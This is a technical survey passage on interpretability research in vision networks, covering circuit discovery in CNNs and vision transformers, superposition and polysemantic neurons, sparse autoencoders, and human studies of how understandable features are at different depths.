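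In the classifier VGG16's graph for "tow truck", wheels and patches of asphalt in the eighth layer combine into "wheel on the road" in the ninth. For the class "jay", GoogLeNet's late bird concepts draw on bird parts, branches and background, while its late background concepts draw only on branches and leaves. The last layer also separates blue jays from other jays, even though both have the same class label.

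Kowal and colleagues also built graphs covering all the layers of three networks. The number of concepts per class peaked at around 20, about 30 to 40% of the way through the network, and fell to about two in the last layer, usually the object and its background. Part of this fall may come from the method, which starts with large regions in the deepest layer and only splits them as it moves to earlier layers. The counts are also for one class at a time, so a final layer with two concepts for tow trucks can still hold thousands across all classes.

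The connection weights are harder to interpret. In graphs of four widely spaced layers, connections grew stronger with depth. When the graphs included every layer, the average weight instead fell in VGG16's later layers and stayed about the same in MViT, a vision transformer.

Two checks suggest that the graphs reflect the networks' computations. Suppressing a discovered concept reduced accuracy faster than suppressing a random direction, and concepts with stronger paths to the output tended to come from regions that produced higher class scores when shown alone. But both checks concern the final output, so they don't confirm any particular connection, such as the one from wheels to "wheel on the road".

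### Circuits in vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tested connections between layers more directly. Its circuits consist of SAE features in the residual stream, and each connection from a feature u to a feature d in the next layer gets a score:

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

Here m is the score of the predicted class minus the average over all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. Suppose u is 3 above its median, each unit of u raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises m by 2. The importance is then 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. This estimates how much m would fall if u returned to its median and affected the output only through d. It is an approximation because the true effect may not be proportional to the change in u.

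To find a circuit, the researchers pick the k features in the last layer that matter most for the class. They then pick the k features in the previous layer with the strongest connections to these, and so on back to the first layer. They also correct the gradients, which are noisy in ViTs, and this raised the score for reproducing a supervised ViT's output from 74.2% to 94.1%.

One circuit shows how the ViT builds a detector for the upper half of a curve. Colour contrasts form a line detector, lines form a curve detector, and lines and curves together form the final feature. These are nearly the same stages as in GoogLeNet, despite the very different architecture. But the circuit averages each feature over all image patches, so it shows that lines contribute to the curve but not where they have to be.

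Another circuit shows how the network processes a photograph of a Granny Smith apple. Features that respond to green dominate up to layer 5 (counting from 0), detectors for round shapes appear in layer 6 and for round fruit in layer 8, and a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9. The researchers compared the features' directions in successive layers to see which features the network had kept and which it had composed from earlier ones. The most similar feature in the next layer was always part of the circuit, and the strongest connections usually led to it, as one would expect if the residual stream preserves features.

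There were three exceptions. Between layers 3 and 4, two features seem to combine into a new one. Their directions have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with the new feature (1 would mean the same direction), while their combination has a similarity of 0.62. Between layers 0 and 1 and between layers 8 and 9, much of the influence seems to come from the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The Granny Smith feature appears between layers 8 and 9, so the circuit includes the features it is built from, green and round, but doesn't fully explain how they combine.

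### Why a circuit can match the output and still miss connections

The researchers measured how well their circuits work on 1,500 ImageNet images. Faithfulness compares the class score m with only the circuit's features active, m(C), to the score with all features active, m(G):

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Features outside the circuit are held at their median activations, and ∅ means that every feature is held there. The causality metric tests the links inside the circuit. The researchers ablate the circuit's features in one layer and measure the proportional drop in the activations of its features in later layers, averaged over layers and features.

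| | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Faithfulness of random circuits | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Causality | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Causality of random circuits | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |

CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. Each score summarises circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, so it doesn't measure the faithfulness of the small example circuits, which have three features per layer.

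The two measures can differ widely because a later feature may get much of its activation from features outside the circuit that hardly vary between images. Suppose a late feature has an activation of 10, of which 5 comes from a "green" feature in the circuit and 5 from other features that are about equally active on every photograph. Setting those other features to their medians barely changes the late feature, so the circuit reproduces its activation almost perfectly. But ablating "green" lowers the late feature only to 5, so causality is 50%.

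Faithfulness also depends on a single number at the end of the network, which many patterns of activation in the middle layers could produce. Completeness, which measures how much of the class score is left after removing the circuit, has the same weakness. Removing the circuits eliminated nearly all of the score in all three models, but each circuit includes the last-layer features that feed the output most directly.

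On the supervised ViT, an earlier method that chooses features by their effect on later layers scored slightly higher on causality (57.2%) but only 56.3% on faithfulness. A circuit can therefore predict the output well without giving a good account of how each layer produces the next.

Individual connections can still be useful for finding misleading features. In the circuit for "freight car", features for graffiti, containers and wheels feed the class feature, although graffiti doesn't make something a freight car. Ablating one such misleading feature in each of seven classes made the ViT better at distinguishing images of the class from images with only the misleading cue. The area under the curve, where 1 is perfect separation, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%.

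### Do simple features pass through unchanged?

GoogLeNet has no residual connections, so each layer must recompute any feature it keeps. For instance, colour-contrast detectors appear in all five of its catalogued layers. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, so an early feature could persist without being recomputed. Fel, Béthune and colleagues examined whether this happens in ResNet-50 in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024).

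They extracted 10,000 features from the layer just before the output and gave each a complexity score:

K = 1 − (1/n) Σ I(fℓ → z)

Here z is the feature's value, and I(fℓ → z) measures how much information about z a linear probe can extract from layer ℓ. K is low for a feature that probes can read from the first layers onward and high for one that becomes readable only at the end. Colours, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks were simple, while ears, whiskers, insect legs and curves were complex. GoogLeNet has curve detectors by its third layer, but K measures when the final version of a feature becomes readable, not when the network first detects something similar.

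Fel and colleagues compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex. At each residual block, they measured how similar the final feature values were to the activations on the direct path and to those the block itself computed. For simple features, the direct path carried nearly all the information from about the third block on. Complex features built up gradually on both paths.

This fits the idea that early colour and line features travel along the residual connections while later ones are composed, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The direct path contains everything in the previous layer, and a feature counts as simple because probes can read it from early layers, so it would be surprising if the direct path did not contain simple features. Similarity also can't establish that later blocks leave a feature unchanged. A better test would remove a simple feature from the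 direct path after the third block and check whether later blocks restore it.

By the end of training, the simple features contributed more to the class scores on average than the complex ones did, though this was not yet true after the first pass through the training data. The most important features also became readable in earlier layers as training went on, so in this network at least, some of what drives a classification is readable long before the last layer.

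## When unrelated concepts share a neuron, are they lost or only stored together?

GoogLeNet first computes a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car feature over units that mainly detect dogs.

The clean unit indicates that the network learned to tell cars and dogs apart, so Olah and colleagues proposed that mixing them saves neurons. A later layer could still distinguish them as long as few photographs show both. The weights show the car signal entering the dog units, but not whether a later layer recovers it.

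Either way, the mixing makes circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

### Three features in two neurons

Like edge, fur and sky before, car, dog and boat can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

car = (1, 0)

dog = (−0.5, 0.87)

boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of whatever the photograph shows. The next layer estimates each feature with a weighted sum followed by ReLU:

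| In the photograph | Sums for car, dog, boat | After ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Car and dog | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ |
| Car, dog and boat | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

ReLU removes the values of −½ in the first row, which are interference from the car. When all three objects are present, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for an empty scene, so that information is lost. A faint car can also disappear beside a clear dog. With strengths of ½ for the car and 1 for the dog, the sum for the car is ½ − ½ = 0.

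How much this matters depends on how often the features occur together. If each one appears independently in a fraction p of photographs, the average squared error is:

3p²(1 − p) · ½ + p³ · 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative to sharing is to give car and dog a neuron each and always guess the average value, p, for boat. This has an average error of p(1 − p). If each object appears in 1% of photographs, sharing gives an error of about 0.00015 and the alternative gives 0.0099, which is 65 times larger. The two errors are equal when p is one third, and sharing is worse for objects more common than that.

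### When training leads to sharing

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks find such arrangements by themselves. Their networks compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The features were artificial: each was zero with a certain probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

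With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how often the features were active. When they were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were equally important and active only 5% of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions, because without it the interference outweighs the benefit of storing extra features.

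Each feature ended up in one of three states: not stored, stored in shared dimensions, or stored in a dimension of its own. As the researchers varied the features' rarity and importance, the best solution switched abruptly from one state to another. To measure how much of a dimension feature i gets, they used:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. In the triangle of car, dog and boat, each feature gets 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ of a dimension.

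The networks also tended to let features interfere if they never occurred together, and to store features at right angles if they often did. This fits the GoogLeNet case, since cars appear in photographs with wheels far more often than with dogs. But Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

### Sharing a neuron without superposition

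A neuron can respond to unrelated things even if the layer has room for all its features. Suppose two neurons store only car and dog, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both objects, but the directions are at right angles, so a weighted sum recovers each feature without interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore define superposition by whether the feature directions overlap and can still be read, not by what single neurons respond to.

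Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, encourages a network to store each feature in several neurons. More neurons then have mixed responses, but the network can end up storing fewer features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated that dropout reduced the number of features in small networks by up to half. They suggest that the extra copies take up space that other features could have used. Some policy networks also have channels that respond to several objects because their activation level encodes which one the agent is heading for.

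Whether a stored feature counts as lost also depends on how you read it. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features point in opposite directions along a single dimension, and any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With a ReLU, the unexplained share approaches zero as the features become rarer. A linear probe that estimates how strong a concept is could therefore make a well-stored concept look half lost. A probe that only decides whether the concept is present is less affected, because it applies a threshold to the weighted sum.

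### Concepts spread over several channels

Fong and Vedaldi studied sharing by asking how many of AlexNet's channels it takes to identify a labelled concept. To outline a concept in an image, they marked the positions where each channel's activation was in its top 0.5%, then trained a weighted combination of these marks. They scored each predicted outline by dividing the area where it overlapped the true outline by the total area the two covered.

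In the first layer, the combination of channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 91.6% of the 682 concepts with outlines, compared with 75.7% in the fifth layer. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training images or very small objects, which are hard to outline on a deep layer's coarse grid, so the drop doesn't show that deep concepts depend on fewer channels. When the task was only to recognise whether a concept was present, the share was about the same in both layers (87.8% and 88.1%).

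In the fifth layer, outlining worked best with 8 channels for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Colour is one of the simplest concepts in the first layer, and it remains readable in this deeper layer, but only from many channels together.

About 15% of first-layer channels were each the best single channel for outlining at least 20 different concepts. Some sharing was inevitable, because there were more than ten concepts per channel. Concepts that shared a channel could also be related. One fifth-layer channel helped to identify sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it detects their torsos.

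These results show that concepts are spread across channels, but they don't establish superposition. A combination can always match the best single channel by giving the others a weight of zero, so if it does better, the other channels must contain additional information about the concept. They could do so without superposition if the features were at right angles to each other but not aligned with the channels. The training method also seems to matter. Combinations improved outlining by a factor of five to six in networks trained without labels, compared with two to four in supervised ones.

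### Splitting shared neurons in the first five layers

Gorton found more direct examples of mixed neurons by training SAEs on the five GoogLeNet layers that the Circuits project had catalogued. The SAEs had two to eight times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and Gorton trained them on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training image.

One second-layer unit, which the catalogue had left unsorted, contributed to several kinds of features: brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabors. A fifth-layer unit responded to object boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The SAE split it into a general boundary detector and a detector for boundaries with fur.

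Gorton confirmed the additional curve detectors with drawn curves like those in the original study, and other sparse autoencoder features closely matched the known units. The layer had therefore represented the missing angles, but in combinations of units, which a catalogue of individual units could not include.

Gorton's SAE also split one of the units that respond to curves in two directions, mainly into three features: one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. She suspected that this third feature was a failure of the SAE, which was trained to minimise:

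‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here the fᵢ are the activations of the SAE's features, and λ sets how strongly training penalises their total. She trained two more SAEs with larger values of λ. The maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-curve features rose.

A likely explanation is that the SAE can represent a left curve either with one left-curve feature or with the double-curve feature plus a correction. The second option requires more total activation, so its penalty grows faster as λ increases. But increasing λ could also split a feature that the network uses as a whole. GoogLeNet has units that respond to dogs' heads facing either way, and if other channels in the layer still differ between left and right, a large enough λ might separate those too. The trend is therefore consistent with a mixture of two unrelated curves but doesn't prove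 it.

Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't estimate how common such neurons are. Still, the examples show that sharing begins by the second layer, where most units have a clear description, so sharing alone can't explain why people struggle to interpret deeper layers. She has also said informally, without giving measurements, that her SAEs produced interpretable features throughout GoogLeNet, including in the final layer.

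### Does sharing increase with depth?

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure this in a single ResNet-50. They compared the channels in layer3 and layer4, the last two of its four main stages.

For each channel, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly, turned them into vectors with CLIP, and sorted the vectors into two to five clusters. They then scored how well separated the clusters are (S), how closely they match the images' class labels (Q), and how clearly CLIP can name each cluster (D). D is based on the gap between the best and second-best matching phrases.

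Because even random data would give scores above zero, Gupta and Kumar compared each score with 20 scores from randomised data, which had mean μ and standard deviation σ. For S, the calibrated score is:

Ŝ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (S − μ) / σ

The polysemanticity index is the product Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂. A channel at chance level scores 0.5 on each factor, so its index is 0.125. The index was clearly higher in layer4, where the median was above layer3's 75th percentile.

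This doesn't necessarily mean that layer4 mixes more unrelated things. Layer4 comes just before the class output, so its clusters should match class labels better even if the amount of mixing is the same. A layer3 channel that mixes two nameless textures found in many classes would get a low index. D also increases when each cluster has a clear name, even if different clusters have the same name.

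The calibration of S has a more basic problem. Gupta and Kumar created random data by rotating all the vectors together. A rotation doesn't change the distances between vectors, so the clusters should remain just as well separated. The comparison they describe therefore can't be used to distinguish real clusters from chance, yet they report that S perfectly separated real channels in layer4 from random data.

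The rankings are also unstable. Ranking the channels with 30 patches instead of 50 produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.41 with the original. Computing D with a different text encoder produced scores that had a correlation of about 0.21 with the original D scores.

Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring layer4 channels by taking an image that strongly activated each channel and replacing the patch responsible. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's usual range. A patch from an unrelated channel lowered it, and a patch from the same cluster placed elsewhere in the image had almost no effect. The activation therefore depends on both the patch's content and its position.

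However, patches from the channel's *other* cluster also lowered the activation. If the channel responds to two unrelated things, these patches should have activated it, since they were among the 50 that did so most strongly before. One possible reason they didn't is that units this deep receive input from much of the image, so a patch may need suitable surroundings to activate them. The result is still better evidence that the clusters differ than that the channel detects both.

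A different measure gives a different pattern. Bereska and colleagues calculate each SAE feature's share pᵢ of the total activation, then estimate the effective number of features as:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of them has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, F peaked in an early layer, fell in the middle layers, rose again and then fell before the output. This is weak evidence about ResNet-50, which is a vision model, but it shows that sharing need not increase steadily with depth. F also depends on the SAE. When the sparsity penalty was too weak, F kept growing as the SAE got larger. Bereska and colleagues also studied a ResNet-18, but they compared each layer's count only with the same layer under different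 training, which doesn't show which layers share most.

In theory, sharing could increase or decrease with depth. A particular breed of dog appears in fewer images than a vertical edge, and rarer features interfere less when stored together. But deep layers usually have more channels, and a classifier can discard details that don't affect the class. So far, the evidence that sharing increases with depth comes from two stages of one network, measured with an index that favours the later stage.

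### Does the network use the separated features separately?

If an SAE finds separate car and dog features, the layer's activations must differ enough to tell the two apart, but this doesn't show that any later layer tells them apart. Shi and colleagues point out that a verbal description can predict a feature's activity well even if the network never uses the feature. They also cite SAEs whose feature directions barely moved from their random starting values but scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. SAEs trained on random networks raise a similar problem.

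An SAE can also leave out information the network needs. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) replaced the final activations of a DINOv2 model with SAE reconstructions. Classification accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.2% with a TopK SAE, and to 77.6% with a simpler SAE.

Even when features are identified correctly, the connections between them can be misleading. In the triangle of car, dog and boat, storing the features in two neurons and reading them out again creates a connection of −½ from car to dog, although neither concept helps to compute the other. In an informal, preliminary note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that such spurious weights appear whenever two connected layers both store features in superposition. Ignoring small weights isn't enough to remove them, because the spurious and real weights overlapped in size in one of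 their toy models. A more principled check is to delete a connection and see whether the network's error rises, but the number of connections to test grows with the square of the number of features.

DUNE, the method that Bağcı and colleagues propose, starts with the images that strongly activate a neuron. For each image, it multiplies the neuron's weights by the previous layer's activations to get each earlier unit's contribution. Dog photographs might activate the neuron through fur and snout units, and car photographs through wheel and window units. DUNE groups images with similar contributions and replaces the neuron with one subunit per group. It assigns each weight to the subunits it clearly belongs to, or divides it equally among all of them if there are none. The subunits' values always add up to the neuron's original value, so the network's output doesn't change.

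*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar split for channels that matter to two classes. The method adds a separate channel for each class and a third that subtracts whatever the first two both include. Unlike DUNE, it requires class labels.

The exact match isn't evidence that a split is correct, because any way of dividing the weights would add up to the same total. DUNE also separates only the causes of the neuron's activation. The next layer still receives only the sum, so it can distinguish a car from a dog only by comparing this neuron with others.

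Bağcı and colleagues tried to remove one concept from a model's captions while keeping the rest. For example, they asked the model whether an image contained a cake and found the subunits that contributed most to a "yes". They then suppressed these subunits and had the model describe the image. At several levels of removal, the captions kept more of the other objects than when the researchers intervened on the original neurons or on SAE features. This is better evidence of separate use than clean-looking images, since the intervention changed one part of the output more than the others. However, the intervention was strong, pushing the subunits to large negative values instead of setting them to zero.

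The corresponding test for GoogLeNet would be to remove the car feature after it has entered the dog units. If later layers use the two features separately, the scores for car classes should fall while those for dog breeds stay the same. Removing the dog feature instead should lower the dog-breed scores and leave the car scores unchanged.

The result would depend on how the researchers remove the feature. In the triangle, deleting everything along the dog direction from a photograph that shows only a car reduces the car's value from 1 to ¾, because the two directions overlap. This drop could look as if the network used the dog feature to detect cars. If the researchers subtract only as much of the dog feature as the readout with ReLU detects, which is zero here, the car's value stays at 1.

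## Do people find deeper features harder to understand?

Studies with human participants do not show features getting steadily harder to understand with depth. In vision transformers, people found SAE features hardest to interpret in the middle layers and easier again near the output. In two convolutional networks, directions found with NMF became somewhat easier to recognise with depth, while single channels showed no clear trend. But the results depend on how researchers test understanding, and some tests can make deep features look clearer than they are.

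### Matching units to a list of concepts

The first large comparisons between layers matched channels to labelled images instead of asking people about them. Network Dissection (2017) used Broden, a collection of about 63,000 images in which annotators had marked colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. For each channel, the method marks the positions where the activation is in its top 0.5%. It then scores the overlap with each concept's region by dividing the area covered by both by the area covered by either, as Fong and Vedaldi later did. A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If the channel marks 100 pixels and the concept covers 100, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough (8/192 ≈ 0.042).

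The evidence that AlexNet shifts from colours and textures in its early layers to objects and parts in the fifth comes from these matches, so it only covers channels that matched something on the list. Broden has no category for shapes, so GoogLeNet's curve detectors would match some other concept or none, although they are among the best-understood units in any network. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, add that matching a listed concept is not the same as being understandable to people.

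More detailed annotations have gaps too. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) compared their features with a dataset of labelled object parts. One feature responded to ships' masts, which the annotators had not marked. Another responded to the blaze on a dog's face, a finer detail than the labelled parts.

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, used a much longer list of 20,000 common English words. They labelled 768 neurons in each of the twelve blocks of four vision transformers: a supervised ViT, DINOv2, CLIP and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. For each neuron, they took the images that activate it most and used CLIP to find the word that fits them best, giving lower scores to words that also fit many other images.

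Colours were the largest category in the first block, where many neurons shared a label. In the supervised ViT, 19 neurons in that block were labelled "green". Textures and materials were common in the early and middle blocks, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The number of different labels per block started below 100 and roughly doubled with depth. ResNet-50 showed the same progression, although its middle layers had more textures and fewer objects than those of the transformers.

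These results show that the subject matter changes with depth, but they don't show whether the neurons become easier or harder to read. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the neurons whose label fitted better than the average for their layer, so each block contributed a similar number, around 320. A block full of confusing neurons would have contributed about as many as a block of clear ones. Their categories also didn't include lines or shapes, which may make colours look more dominant in the first block than they are.

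Colour labels had almost vanished by the last block, but information about colour may have remained. Fong and Vedaldi could still read colours from AlexNet's fifth layer by combining many channels, and labels for single neurons would miss such combinations.

### Human ratings in every layer

The most complete human ratings so far come from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the 2025 study that trained SAEs on every layer of a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP. For each layer, the researchers randomly selected 640 SAE features and raw neurons. They looked at the images and patches that activated each one most, along with class names, then rated whether it was interpretable (1 for yes, 0.5 for maybe and 0 for no) and briefly explained it. They did not know whether they were rating a feature or a neuron.

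Because people who work on interpretability may see patterns that others don't, the researchers also recruited 16 students without specialist knowledge. Each spent about two hours rating displays on the same scale. Both groups rated SAE features clearly higher than neurons in every layer, and ratings were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle ones.

Some middle-layer features responded to the narrow space between two objects, or to vanishing points, where parallel lines seem to meet in the distance. Both concepts are readable by the definition used here, because people can state them. But raters needed considerable effort to find them, since the top images may have no object, colour or texture in common. For example, to identify a vanishing-point feature from photographs of a corridor, a railway and a street, a rater would have to notice their shared geometry.

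Some middle-layer features have plain names. For example, one in layer 5 (counting from 0) can be called a detector for animals' foreheads, even though foreheads look quite different from one species to another.

The way the researchers displayed the features may also have contributed to the dip. Showing individual patches made many early features readable, and the researchers found class names especially informative for late ones. Middle-layer features may have gained less from either. A late feature that responds mostly to one class is easy to describe when the class name is next to the images, but no class name describes a vanishing point.

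Some evidence suggests that the middle layers are also more complicated. In deeper layers, an SAE generally needed more features, or had to use more of them at once, to reach the same reconstruction error, but the last two layers needed fewer. This pattern fits the recovery in ratings near the output, though it doesn't explain why people find the early layers easier to understand than the middle ones.

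The researchers also annotated 200 features in every layer of each model, 6,600 in total, and cross-checked one another's interpretations. They sorted the features into eleven categories:

| Type of feature | Categories |
|---|---|
| Simple visual properties | Line, shape, colour, texture |
| Content of the scene | Object, background, semantic |
| Place in the image | Positional |
| No single clear description | Miscellaneous, polysemantic, uninterpretable |

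The "object" category covered anything concrete and identifiable, including sky, ground and a dog's nose. The "semantic" category covered consistent high-level concepts that might not have a one-word name. Colours and other simple properties were common in early layers, and objects were common in late ones. The three models showed similar patterns even though they were trained differently.

The annotations avoid one weakness of automatic labels, because people could describe patterns that weren't on any list. But they don't fully establish that the descriptions are right, because the ratings record only whether a person thought they saw a common pattern. Nobody tested whether the descriptions predicted how the features would respond to new images.

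Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also collected ratings from 38 volunteers in their study of *FaCT*, a type of classifier with a built-in SAE whose features determine its output. FaCT traces each feature's activation back to the pixels that produced it. In a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, features from an earlier layer included red dots, curves, tiles and small animals' legs. Later features included babies' faces, shorelines, arches and ping-pong balls, but also red surfaces, so a simple colour concept can still have its own feature late in a network.

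The volunteers rated 100 early and 100 late features on a five-point scale, along with 30 channels from each layer. They found the features much more interpretable than the channels at both depths. Some volunteers saw only the top images for a feature, while others also saw which pixels had activated it. Seeing the pixels helped most with early features, including one for upward-facing curves, whose rating rose by 2.5 points.

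Seeing the pixels raised ratings by about half a point for early features that had scored 2.5 or less from images alone. Some of this rise may be due to chance, because features selected for low ratings from one group of people tend to get higher ratings from another group even without extra help. But the larger gain for early features agrees with evidence from the patch displays in the vision transformer study that photographs of whole scenes can make an early feature look more obscure than it is.

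### Can people predict what activates a unit?

A stricter way to measure understanding is to ask people to predict a unit's response. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely do. Participants then chose which of two new images activates the unit more, so random guessing would be right half the time.

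More than 1,900 people took part in the experiment, which covered about 84 units from each of nine models. Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model when the examples were photographs. Synthetic feature visualisations helped less. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to understand, and the newest models, ConvNeXt and a ViT, scored slightly below GoogLeNet.

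For most of the models, a layer's position was a poor predictor of how well people did. The exceptions were two versions of CLIP, a ResNet and a ViT, for which people did better on later layers. The correlation was much weaker for the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder. They left out the very first convolutional layers because people can read those filters directly.

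The scores of around 80% came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new images were among those that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. The researchers also tested two models, a ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet, with less extreme images. Accuracy fell sharply even with images from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and it fell almost to chance when participants were given synthetic visualisations.

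People had therefore learned what the unit's strongest responses look like, but much less about its ordinary behaviour. Similarly, the weak responses of GoogLeNet's curve detectors were much harder to explain than their strong ones. Units that people understood well in the easy task weren't always easy to understand in the harder ones.

These experiments tested single channels, which often mix several features. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared 80 channels from each of ResNet-50 and VGG16 with directions found by NMF. For each channel, they took the 300 images that activated it most, used NMF to find ten directions in the layer's activations, and selected the direction that was most often the strongest. Changing these directions affected the class scores at least as much as changing the channels, so the comparison didn't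 favour clear but unimportant directions.

| | NMF directions | Single channels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, ResNet-50 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| Correct choices, VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% |
| Correlation with depth, ResNet-50 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Correlation with depth, VGG16 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Only the correlations for NMF directions were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These correlations were moderate, with depth accounting for about 12 to 14% of the variation between directions (the square of the correlation). The 80 units were spread over 43 layers of ResNet-50, an average of fewer than two per layer, which is too few to show what happens in any particular layer.

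This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the dip in vision transformers. A correlation summarises a straight-line trend, so it can be positive even if scores fall at first and then rise more strongly. The two studies also used different architectures, ways of finding features and measures of understanding.

### Choosing correctly without understanding

In these two-choice tasks, people can choose correctly without knowing what a unit detects. If the nine images that barely activate the unit all show monkeys, and one of the two new images does too, a participant can pick the other one. To reduce this problem, Colin and colleagues chose contrast images from the same ImageNet classes as the activating images, or from related classes, but they judged this only partly successful.

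Colin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this shortcut helps. They repeated the earlier task for a ResNet-50 and a ViT, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit detects. Participants scored 60.0% for the ResNet and 53.6% for the ViT, rather than the expected 50%.

The difference is large enough to reverse the ranking of the two models. In the 2023 experiment, people scored 83% for the ResNet and 80% for the ViT, but the ResNet's score is 23 points above its new baseline, while the ViT's is more than 26 points above its own.

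The shortcut could also distort comparisons between layers. A late unit often responds to a few classes, so the images that barely activate it usually show other kinds of things and are easy to rule out. An early unit may respond to a texture that appears in photographs of almost anything, which would make elimination harder. Part of the rise with depth for NMF directions could come from this difference, especially since the attempt to remove it only partly succeeded. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the control with uninformative images separately for each layer.

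### Do some models have clearer late features?

For their main experiment, Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants can't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. Both first show participants a synthetic visualisation of an SAE feature, nine images that activate it strongly, and heatmaps of where it activates. In one task, participants click where they expect the feature to activate in a new image. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

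The score for a click depends on how the heatmap's value at that point ranks among all the pixels. If p is the fraction of pixels with a value no higher than the one clicked, and m is the same fraction for the heatmap's average value, the score is:

s = 0.5 · p/m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click on a pixel of average value therefore scores 0.5, whether the feature responds to a small spot or half the image. For example, if m is 0.7, a click with p = 0.85 scores 0.75.

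The researchers scored the descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is the similarity, measured with CLIP, between a description and close-ups of the places where the feature responded most, with 0.19 expected by chance. Agreement is the similarity between different participants' descriptions of the same feature. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people and features from six vision transformers. These include DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learns from images and captions.

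| Model | Clicks (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four models all scored below ViT-B, the supervised model in their size class, on clicks, plausibility and agreement. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used the same 559 images for every model and tested the three features that mattered most for classifying each image, so the scores describe features that affect the output, not a random sample of features.

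The study tests only each model's final representation, so it can't show whether features get harder to understand in deeper layers. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they did worst on them in the clicking task and agreed least about what they were. The ratings of every layer, which included DINOv2, were also based on whether a feature seemed interpretable to people, so a layer with high ratings could contain features that people confidently misunderstand.

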